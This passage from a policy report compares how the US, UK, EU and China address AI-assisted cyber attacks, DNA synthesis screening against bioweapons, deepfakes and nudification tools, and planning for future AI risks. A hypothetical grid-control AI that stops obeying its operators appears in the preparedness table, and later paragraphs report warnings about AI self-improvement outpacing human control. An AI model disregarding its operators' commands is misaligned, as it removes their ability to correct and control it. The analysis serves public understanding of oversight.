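Narayan also promised a National Cyber Action Plan to cover the wider economy. The government first meant to publish it by the end of 2025, according to *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026). Ministers postponed it in July, when Keir Starmer resigned, and again in November, and the Cabinet Office published the *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026) on 9 December. The separate Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 covers the government's own systems and is backed by over £210 million,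 according to the trade association ADS.

The UK's new plan has more than 40 measures. The Cabinet Office's *Security Minister issues Call to Action at a moment of “national reckoning”* (2026) lists a centre in Manchester to train people to deal with AI-driven threats, a new legal defence for security companies that test other organisations' systems, and £60 million for a Cyber Shield. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the Shield as a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response", meaning AI agents that detect attacks and act against them. The NCSC will also get a £70 million vulnerability centre.

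Most of the measures for companies in the UK's National Cyber Action Plan are voluntary. Martin found in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan creates no new legal duties apart from measures on ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Ministers warn that they "will not hesitate to intervene further" if resilience falls short, but do not specify how they will judge whether it has.

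Dan Jarvis, the security minister, argued that old vulnerabilities "are not fixed through greater guardrails on AI alone". AISI's figures support his argument. If a freely available model can match today's best closed models within months, safeguards on the closed models cannot protect a badly maintained system for long.

### How firm are the promises?

The five questions from the first section show different gaps in Gold Eagle and in the extension of the British programme.

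| Question | US: Gold Eagle | UK: extension of the hardening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who will act? | Treasury, with CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director | Government Cyber Unit, with departments |
| What will they do? | Coordinate scanning, check flaws, and rank and distribute patches | Use frontier AI to find and fix flaws in government systems |
| By when? | Form it by 2 July 2026; no target for results | "Urgent", but no date |
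| With what money? | Existing budgets | Narayan gave no sum |
| Under what legal power? | Executive order, which binds agencies but not companies | None cited; these are the government's own systems |

The written commitment to Gold Eagle is more specific than the British promise, because the order has a named lead and a deadline. But its funding is weaker than the table suggests. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the Treasury did not specifically request money for Gold Eagle for the 2027 financial year. The British government can carry out its promise without anyone else's consent, and it has already published results from the pilots.

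China and the EU rely more on legal duties to report flaws, which are not specific to AI. Chinese regulations of 2021 give makers of network products two days to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Unlike Gold Eagle, both rules bind companies. The Chinese rule also gives the state early knowledge of unpatched flaws. This creates the kind of target that worries Moussouris, and a state could use such flaws for its own attacks.

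### Can poorly funded operators use these tools?

In its plan, the White House accepts that many owners of critical infrastructure have limited financial resources, and answers that AI systems can be excellent defensive tools. Critics can fairly object that these tools will mostly help organisations that already have good security teams. A small town's water company may have only one employee to look after its computers.

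In the British pilot, £13,000 covered nine organisations for a month, which suggests that the price of using a model is not the main obstacle. But those organisations had specialists to check the findings and developers to fix the code. The water company has neither, and it probably bought the software that controls its pumps. If a model finds a flaw in that software, the company has to wait for the manufacturer to write a patch, and then may be unable to stop the pumps to install it.

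American policy offers these operators more access to tools than money to pay for them. In the order, Trump told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would fund the tools and services for states and local authorities. The budget office had to look for grants, but only for applicants developing ways to detect vulnerabilities, so these would not necessarily help a hospital that only wants to use such a tool. Outside the federal government, California announced its own AI cyber-defence programme in August 2026, and the Center for Internet Security (2026), a non-profit, started a pilot with OpenAI in September for state and local governments and infrastructure operators.

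The British government offers the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to vulnerabilities. This is useful to an operator with no money, although someone still has to read the alert and act on it. The European Commission's January 2025 plan for hospital cybersecurity proposed vouchers that member states could give to smaller hospitals, which comes closer to paying for that work. China's 2021 regulations on critical infrastructure require operators to guarantee the staff and money for security themselves.

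Central programmes can still help operators that never use an AI tool. If Gold Eagle persuades one manufacturer to patch a program that three thousand clinics use, each clinic only has to install the update. The objection is therefore strongest for old or custom-built systems that nobody maintains, and for operators with no one to install updates.

Money is not the only obstacle. In July 2026 British ministers wrote personally to every company in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest firms on the London stock market, asking them to sign a pledge on cyber resilience. According to Martin, fewer than 15 signed when the pledge launched.

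## What do governments promise against AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons?

Making a biological or chemical weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill, whereas a cyber attack can take place entirely on computers. Governments can therefore intervene when someone tries to buy materials, as well as at the AI model and in the public-health system that detects outbreaks and treats the people who fall ill.

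Developers add safeguards to their models, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests and running separate software that blocks such conversations. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models, because the company could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such safeguards only affect people who use the developer's own service, and do little about open-weight models.

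Many biological projects need synthetic DNA, which specialist companies make to order. Checking these orders at the point of sale works whichever AI model the buyer has used. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes synthesis as the key chokepoint because it turns a digital sequence into physical genetic material.

Public-health measures, such as disease monitoring, vaccines and spare hospital capacity, are the most broadly useful because they also help in natural epidemics. But they start to work only after somebody has been infected.

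### How DNA synthesis screening works

DNA stores genetic instructions as a long sequence of chemical units called nucleotides. A researcher who needs a particular gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it to the laboratory. Companies began to screen these orders in the late 2000s, after a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier in 2006 without adequate checks. Screening usually has three steps:

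1. Software compares the order with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. A match does not prove bad intent, because vaccine researchers need some of the same sequences.
2. The company verifies the customer's identity and reason for ordering. A university virologist with an approved project can usually provide evidence of both within a day. A month-old firm with no laboratory probably can't.
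3. If doubts remain, the company refers the order to the authorities, which in the United States include the FBI. It also keeps a record, so that investigators can later trace who ordered what.

Some laboratories make DNA on site with benchtop synthesisers, so no company sees an order. Screening can cover this DNA only if the machine itself checks each job.

The comparison in the first step depends on the quality of the list. Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools make it easier to design sequences that evade screening, and that policies built on fixed lists may soon become obsolete. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without saying so, but a buyer rejected by one company can look for a less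 careful one.

### What the American plan promised and what followed

In its 2025 plan, the White House recommended that all institutions with federal research funding use DNA suppliers and machines with robust screening and customer checks. It wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" by suppliers, but gave no date or budget for this.

A 2024 framework from President Biden's government had already tied federal funding to screening. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, suppliers were due to start screening sequences of 200 nucleotides or more on 26 April 2025, and sequences of 50 or more on 13 October 2026. Nine days after the first date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. In the meantime, a health department notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework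 for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, told researchers only that a new version was coming.

The White House issued the replacement DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that institutions with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

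NIST will set the standards and test the screening systems, and the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. Because one researcher's violation can count against a whole university, universities have a strong reason to control purchases. 王 (2026), citing an article in *Science*, reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that the biologist Drew Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

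The White House has therefore kept its promise on enforcement, but late, as the policy will not take full effect until October 2027, a year after the old framework would have reached the 50-nucleotide standard. NIST's work is also "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy doubted that the agency would get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

The policy's larger weakness is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Trump's 2025 order aimed to extend screening to research without federal money, which includes an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. Many suppliers may screen every customer anyway, because running two systems is awkward, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also objected that the policy applies to new benchtop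 machines but not to the many already in laboratories. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older machines but does not require them to.

The plan also promised that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would work with industry on a way for synthesis suppliers to share data and identify fraudulent or malicious customers. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* explains that a buyer could split a dangerous sequence among several companies, none of which would see enough of it to become suspicious. Hopkins proposed an independent database that would receive reports from all suppliers without showing them each other's customers, and thought Congress would probably have to fund it.

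This promise appears unfulfilled. Under the new policy, suppliers report flagged orders to federal authorities, but that does not help if an order is divided into parts that each look harmless. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was still warning about such orders after the policy came out.

Only Congress can close the gap for private buyers. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill in January 2026 to require screening across the whole market, and the House of Representatives has a similar one. Major American synthesis companies support such a law, partly because those that screen now have to compete with others that save money by not screening. In June, life scientists, security experts and former White House officials also called for mandatory screening in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Both bills were still pending in November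 and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January 2027. NTI already hopes the next Congress will act.

### British, EU and Chinese rules

To increase synthetic nucleic acid screening, Britain currently publishes voluntary guidance and the United States attaches conditions to public funding. The European Commission has proposed making screening compulsory for the whole market. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares these three options for the EU.

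| | Current position | Who is covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026; full force in October 2027 | Institutions with federal life-science funding, and their suppliers | Loss of federal funding |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | All users and suppliers, voluntarily | None |
| EU | Proposal of December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |
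| China | No national screening policy | Companies that choose to screen | None |

The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who buys or sells synthetic DNA in the country and gives developments in AI as one reason for caution. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, reported in August that ministers were considering going further. One option was to amend existing laws so that suppliers would have to check that their customers were legitimate and report worrying orders. The government was also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities that hold large sets of genetic data. A spokesperson said only that ministers were "not standing still".

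The economic case for a British screening law looks good. *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) cites an analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening in the UK. The ratio depends heavily on how likely an attack is and how much screening reduces the risk, and nobody knows either well. The costs are more certain, and free screening software has lowered them.

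The EU proposal is the strictest, because it would cover private buyers and carry large fines. The European Commission justified it on the grounds that national rules were "divergent or absent". The screening rules are one part of the proposed European Biotech Act, whose main purpose is to make European health biotechnology more competitive, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Progress has been slow, with health ministers holding their first policy debate on the regulation in June 2026, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported. Until the regulation takes effect, European suppliers have no EU-wide duty to screen.

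China has had a general Biosecurity Law since 2021, but Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the largest market without national guidance on synthesis screening. Earlier versions of TC260's safety framework, by contrast, listed AI help with biological weapons as a risk. Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, do screen as members of an international industry group.

American buying power could spread screening further than diplomacy has. Buyers in the United States make about 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases, and foreign suppliers would have to meet American rules to keep those customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that such rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. That estimate is too high for the present policy, because a Chinese or European supplier can ignore the policy and still sell to private American buyers.

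### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

Britain's largest recent promise in this area is about defending against disease rather than controlling DNA sales. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit that will use frontier AI to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists its first two tasks as detecting new threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Lab will work with the UK's health security, animal health and defence science agencies, and will help the medicines regulator prepare for emergencies and for AI-designed medicines.

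The government is providing £100 million of the headline total of up to £300 million. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing power, credits for using its models and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Two-thirds of the total is therefore mostly in services, which the Lab cannot use to pay biologists or equip a laboratory. The Lab will also depend on companies whose models are part of the risk, although they have useful expertise and few other organisations could supply such models. The British company Basecamp Research will provide expertise and access to its biological AI models. Google DeepMind's scientists will collaborate on research, and the company may also provide access to its models.

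The Cabinet Office has yet to give details of the scientific advisory committee. Its announcement includes no director, location, opening date or funding period, and no target such as how many days sooner the Lab should detect an outbreak. The government hopes to attract philanthropic money later. On the five questions from the first section, the promise is strong on money, fairly clear on who will act, and weak on dates and measurable results.

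### Chemical weapons

These documents contain much less about chemical weapons than about biological ones. The White House includes chemical weapons in its plans for testing frontier models, and the EU Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to assess the risk. But the American plan has a section on biosecurity and none on chemicals, and the British Lab is only for biological threats.

One reason may be that governments already control the materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans these weapons and requires member states to declare and restrict listed chemicals, and international inspectors check that they comply. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspection body. But existing controls on chemicals don't determine what a model should refuse to explain, so the new promises on chemical weapons are almost entirely about model testing and safeguards.

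### How much does AI add to the danger?

Some specialists think AI already adds a great deal to the danger. Mehta and Hopkins argue that generative AI now affects nearly every step in developing a biological weapon, from the first idea to obtaining materials. According to The Star, the *New York Times* reported in April 2026 that chatbots had given scientists instructions for making and using such weapons. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of models for this and other risks.

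The chatbot transcripts are good evidence that safeguards can fail, but weaker evidence that an attack has become easy. The people asking the questions were scientists, who could recognise a useful answer. A beginner still has to do delicate laboratory work, and notice and correct mistakes, to turn a written answer into a weapon.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested that practical gap. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience were randomly assigned to use either AI models or only the internet for a set of tasks related to virus research. About 5% of the AI group completed the central tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. Models have also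 improved a great deal since mid-2025, when those tested were current, so the result is a poor guide to how much a beginner could do with the best ones now.

The trial also leaves out specialised biological models, which learn from genetic data rather than ordinary text. According to Hopkins, chatbots mainly increase the number of people who could make a known weapon, while some biological models could help an expert create a pathogen that is more harmful than existing ones or evades current vaccines. Scientists have already used AI to create new kinds of viruses. This work could help medicine, but it also shows that the second danger is not purely theoretical. Evo 2, a large biological model from February 2025, is much smaller than frontier chatbots, so a rule that covers only the largest general-purpose models could miss systems like it.

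These views imply different spending priorities. If chatbots are the main problem, safeguards on popular models are a good investment, because beginners depend most on the help those safeguards block, and developers pay for much of the work. If specialised models are the main problem, chatbot refusals achieve less, and governments would do better to control access to the most dangerous biological data and pay for screening software that can detect unfamiliar harmful sequences.

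People who doubt that AI changes much, or who expect safeguards to fail, have a strong case for general defence. 王 reported that Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but "only one of many" measures, because there are other ways to alter a pathogen, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats prevention as one task alongside detection, attribution, response and resilience. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that using AI to expand defences deserves at least as much attention as the threat.

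General defence is the safer use of additional public money while the evidence is this uncertain, because an early-warning system or a faster vaccine would also save lives in a natural pandemic. But it is slow to build, and even a fast vaccine comes too late for the first people infected. DNA screening is cheap enough that governments can do both. There is a case for extending screening to private buyers even if AI adds little to the danger, since the smallpox fragment was sent by post sixteen years before ChatGPT existed.

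## What do governments promise against deepfakes, fraud and abusive images?

Fake nude photographs and cloned voices already have victims, while AI-assisted biological attacks are still mostly forecasts. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that it seems to show a real person doing or saying something. A schoolgirl whose classmates share a fake nude picture of her can show it to the police, and can often tell them who made it and with which app. Legislators therefore don't have to guess what the harm will look like, and they can often extend existing laws. Fraud is a crime whether the voice on the phone is real or cloned, and many countries already punished people for publishing real intimate photographs without consent.

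Governments have put duties on the people who make or post fakes, the platforms that display them and the companies that supply the tools. China and the EU also require labels on AI-generated content in general. Most of these rules are new, and the EU changed some of its own in July 2026.

| Measure | Main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US: Take It Down Act | No publishing of intimate images, real or fake, without consent; platforms remove them within 48 hours of a request | Offence since May 2025; removal duty since 19 May 2026 |
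| US: White House plan, passage on courts | Help courts to deal with fake evidence | Recommendations without dates |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No creating or requesting of fake intimate images without consent | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| UK: Crime and Policing Act 2026 | No making or supplying of nudification tools; platforms remove intimate images within 48 hours | Passed on 29 April 2026; start dates partly unclear |
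| China: labelling measures | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| EU: AI Act, deepfake labels | Visible labels on deepfakes | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| EU: AI Act, hidden marks | Marks that software can read | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| EU: AI Act, nudification ban | No AI systems that make intimate images without consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |

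### The American removal duty

Under the Take It Down Act, a platform that receives a valid request has 48 hours to remove a nonconsensual intimate image and any duplicates. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) says the rule covers websites, apps and online services where users post their own content, and that each violation can cost $53,088. Publishing such an image is a separate crime. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, a deepfake of an adult qualifies only if it is sexually explicit, shows an identifiable person who did not consent, and is not a matter of public concern. The publisher must also have intended or caused harm.

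Under the removal duty, victims don't have to find out who made the picture or go to court. But they first have to discover that the picture exists, and within 48 hours strangers can copy it to other sites, where victims have to request removal again.

The duty also does little to restrict the tools that make these images. In May 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer regulator that enforces the duty, sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. The FTC (2026) objected that the companies gave victims no way to request removal. A site could presumably meet that objection by adding a request form and handling requests within two days, while still making fake nude images of people for its customers.

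### British and European bans on nudification tools

Britain first targeted the people who make fake intimate images. Parliament passed a law against creating or requesting such images in June 2025, but ministers did not bring the offence into force until February 2026. According to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), they acted after Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, caused a scandal by producing sexualised pictures of real people.

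The UK's Crime and Policing Act targets suppliers with a new offence of making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a nudification tool, according to the UK government. A related offence covers tools that generate child sexual abuse images and carries up to five years in prison. The Act also has a 48-hour removal duty like the American one, and people who fail to comply are personally criminally liable, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026).

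It is less clear which of these provisions are in force. In *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), Kingsley Napley expected the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* to take effect on 29 June, but the Act's official online text has carried a notice that Part 5 contains provisions not yet in force or without a settled date. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) expressed pride in being "the minister who banned" the use of AI to create such images. That is accurate for the people who make them, but it does not settle whether prosecutors can yet charge a supplier.

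The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans companies from supplying AI systems whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers general systems that lack reasonable safeguards, if users can predictably and repeatedly get such images from them without significant technical changes. An image generator can stay on the market if it blocks these requests and its developer fixes the workarounds that users find.

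The ban has two important gaps. The AI Act does not treat someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes as a "deployer", so national criminal law has to deal with a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home. The ban also covers only exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, so it excludes a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini. Such pictures were a large part of the Grok scandal. A study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of its sample, and about four in five of these people appeared to be women (reported in Computer Weekly, 2026).

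European legislators deliberately kept their ban narrow because they had to justify it as a limit on free expression. Minnesota's nudification ban may be too broad. In July 2026 Musk's company xAI sued to block it under the First Amendment. Masnick (2026), a technology writer who thinks the apps deserve "social shunning", nevertheless considered the law far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. It is hard to define the harmful tools without also covering ordinary image editing. The EU's test of reasonable safeguards is a sensible answer, although companies and regulators will now argue over what is reasonable.

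### How labels work, and where they fail

Labels are meant to stop people from being deceived, and there are several kinds:

- **Visible notice:** words or a symbol that viewers can see, such as "AI-generated" in the corner of a video.
- **Metadata:** a hidden record inside the file of which system made it. Software can read this record, and a digital signature can show whether anyone has changed it.
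- **Watermark:** a faint pattern in the content itself, for example in the brightness of thousands of pixels or in a model's choice of words. People don't notice it, but a detector can.
- **Fingerprint:** a short code that the company calculates from each output and stores, so that it can later check whether a file came from its system.

Each method fails in different ways, so regulators combine them. The second draft of the EU's code of practice on labelling paired secured metadata with a watermark and left fingerprints optional, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Take Shape as Second Draft Code Released* (2026).

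China's measures require AI services to add both visible labels and metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded videos and tell viewers if a video is AI-generated. If there is no metadata but the user declares that AI was involved, or the platform's software finds traces of it, the platform must warn viewers that the video may be AI-generated. The measures ban maliciously removing or forging labels. However, a customer can ask the AI service for a copy without the visible label if the customer accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a record for at least six months.

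In the EU, the company that supplies an AI system must add the hidden marks. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the organisation that uses the system must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest if nobody has reviewed it. The July amendments gave suppliers of existing systems four more months, until 2 December 2026, but only for the hidden marks. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, pointed out that the duty to label deepfakes was not delayed.

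By August more than 180 organisations had signed the voluntary code, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That month Anthropic also explained how it would mark text written by its model Claude, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026).

Tests from before the EU's deadlines found poor labelling by both AI image generators and social media platforms. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38% had adequate watermarking. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a fake video, with its metadata intact, to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, in a notice in the description, where few people look. The EU's new duties should increase the share of generators with adequate watermarking.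 They are less likely to make platforms warn viewers, because the AI Act's labelling duties fall on suppliers and users of AI systems, while China's also fall on platforms.

Labels can fail for technical reasons. A screenshot loses the metadata, heavy editing can damage a watermark, and someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can often switch the watermark off. Once most honest creators label their content, viewers may also trust an unlabelled fake more than they should. And a label is almost useless to the schoolgirl at the beginning of this section, because a fake nude picture humiliates her even if everybody knows it is fake.

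### Fraud and false evidence

Fraudsters don't label their deepfakes either, and none of the new measures in Narayan's October statement was aimed at deepfake fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most people whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The rule applies to fraud in general, so victims have the same claim whether the caller used a cloned voice or impersonated someone without AI.

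American regulators are at an earlier stage. Newsroom America reported that in September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to update its rule against impersonating governments and businesses, because systems that decide who sees an advertisement may help scams spread. The request itself imposes no new requirements.

The White House's plan makes new recommendations on only one deepfake problem, false evidence in court. The plan recommends that NIST "consider developing" its programme for testing deepfake detectors into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. The Department of Justice should comment on any proposed changes to the federal rules of evidence, and advise agencies that decide cases to "explore" a standard similar to the draft Rule 901(c). Under that draft, a party who says a recording is fake must first show that a jury could reasonably find it fake. The other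 side must then prove that the recording is more likely than not genuine. This would stop lawyers from casting doubt on damaging videos simply because deepfakes exist. The recommendations name the bodies responsible but include no deadlines or funding, and the words "consider" and "explore" commit those bodies to very little.

### Enforcement so far

The United States has the clearest results. James Strahler, an Ohio man, became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act when he pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone and had posted over 700 images to a website for child sexual abuse material. A court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The sentence also covered cyberstalking and obscene images of children, so it is a poor guide to the punishment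 for a deepfake alone. Experts quoted in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) warned that such prosecutions are becoming harder.

In June 2026 American officials made the first seizure under the Act, taking two domain names from a site with hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. Italian police had reported the site, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. One seizure can remove far more images than individual requests if several countries cooperate.

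The removal duty has a shorter enforcement record. Besides warning the 12 nudification companies, the FTC reminded 15 large platforms of their obligations and opened a website for complaints. The warnings were not formal findings that anyone had broken the law. The most useful figure would be the share of valid requests that platforms meet within 48 hours, but the complaints will cover only the failures that victims report.

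Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation into X over Grok on 12 January. Within three days X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people, so the threat of enforcement may have helped before any penalty. Early in the investigation, Ofcom confirmed in its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026) that it had issued no notices of contravention to X or xAI.

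The EU's ban on AI nudification tools is too new to have led to any fines, which could reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium's parliament had not set a date to vote on the necessary law.

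China reports the largest enforcement numbers. In June 2025 its internet regulator announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items. These figures predate the labelling measures and cover several kinds of violation, so they are better evidence of the regulator's reach than of how well labelling works.

### Are promises most specific where harm is already visible?

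The laws on intimate images specify who must act, which images count, how many hours a platform has to act and the penalty for a violation. Few promises about future risks are nearly as specific, but the American DNA screening policy, with its threshold of 50 nucleotides, shows that a government can write exact rules for an attack that has not happened.

Governments did make specific promises in response to visible harm, but mainly through criminal and online safety law, and most of these promises don't appear in the national AI strategies. The White House plan mentions the Take It Down Act as a law already passed. Hanson and Levitt (2026), two British ministers, traced their ban on nudification tools to a strategy on violence against women and girls and to an amendment from Baroness Bertin, a member of the House of Lords. The EU's ban came from legislators who were amending the AI Act after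 the Grok scandal.

Fraud victims are as easy to find as victims of fake nude images, and they can often say exactly how much they lost, yet the AI-specific promises to them are the vaguest. The visibility of victims probably matters less than whether a government can impose a duty on someone within its reach. A platform can delete a picture in two days, but it cannot recover money that a fraudster has already moved abroad.

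## How do governments prepare for risks that have not yet appeared?

Before a risk has harmed anyone, officials have to decide what to prepare for without knowing what the first case will look like. They have five main methods. The table applies each to a hypothetical problem in which the AI system that balances supply and demand on a country's electricity grid stops following its operators' commands.

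| Method | What officials do | In the grid example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk register | Rank dangers by likelihood and harm | Estimate the chance of this failure and the cost of a blackout |
| Scenario exercise | Describe several possible futures and test policies in each | Imagine one future in which AI runs every grid and another in which engineers have returned to older software |
| Monitoring | Choose warning signs and track them | Count how often operators have to override the system |
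| Research funding | Pay for knowledge and tools that don't exist yet | Fund ways to detect that the system is disregarding instructions |
| Capability-based planning | List what the government must be able to do in many different crises | Make sure engineers can run the grid by hand, which also helps after a storm or a cyber attack |

### Gaps in the British risk register

Britain's National Risk Register is a public list of the emergencies the government plans for. It draws on the National Security Risk Assessment, in which officials estimate how likely each emergency is and how much damage it would do. An influenza pandemic topped the register from 2008 to 2020. But according to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Britain's preparations did not allow for people who spread a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19.

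Mengesha and colleagues argue that the register is even less suited to AI. Officials need a likelihood for each entry, but experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. The underlying assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years away and any risk that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. The sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, and the government published a new register in 2025, so the exact figures may be out of date. The register also classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a slow, ongoing pressure, so officials do not plan for a sudden AI emergency.

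Other critics had already called the register incomplete. A 2021 article from RUSI, a defence think tank, was titled *Half of the national risk register is missing*. A 2023 review by the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to how risks depend on each other. A ranking still helps ministers with a fixed budget choose between floods and other emergencies with a long record, but it is much less useful for an event that has never happened.

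### Scenarios and warning signs

Scenario writers can describe several possible futures without saying which is most likely. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that officials first developed in 2023. There are now five, ranging from one in which AI progress slows and causes less disruption than expected to one in which progress takes off, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026).

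*AI Scenarios 2030* is meant to help policymakers test their assumptions and write policies that would work in different futures. For example, a department might plan a four-year programme to retrain office workers as data analysts. Few workers may need the retraining if AI progress slows, and if progress accelerates sharply, AI may be doing the analysts' work before the first group finishes. A shorter course that people can take when they lose a job would make sense in both cases.

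The Government Office for Science labels the document "not a statement of policy", so it does not commit any department to running such a test. Mengesha and colleagues object that the scenarios describe possible worlds without working out what the government would need to be able to do in them, though they accept that exploring those worlds may be a necessary first step.

Monitoring can show governments which possible AI developments are actually happening. On 30 November 2026, the AI Security Institute published *Technical primer*, a guide to one development that worries it, the use of AI to build better AI. The primer explains that AI agents at the leading companies already write code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. It also covers the evidence that would help governments track this development. One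 sensible warning sign would be a company letting its models set the priorities and judge the results.

AISI told the prime minister in a public letter that AI self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that today's safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems. AISI also described itself as highly uncertain.

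A warning sign is of little use unless someone has already agreed how to respond to it. Some AI companies have made "if-then commitments" to apply a particular safeguard if a model develops a certain dangerous ability. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the published thresholds differ substantially between companies, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They argue that governments need similar arrangements, settled well in advance, that specify who will act and with what authority and resources.

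### How capability-based planning works

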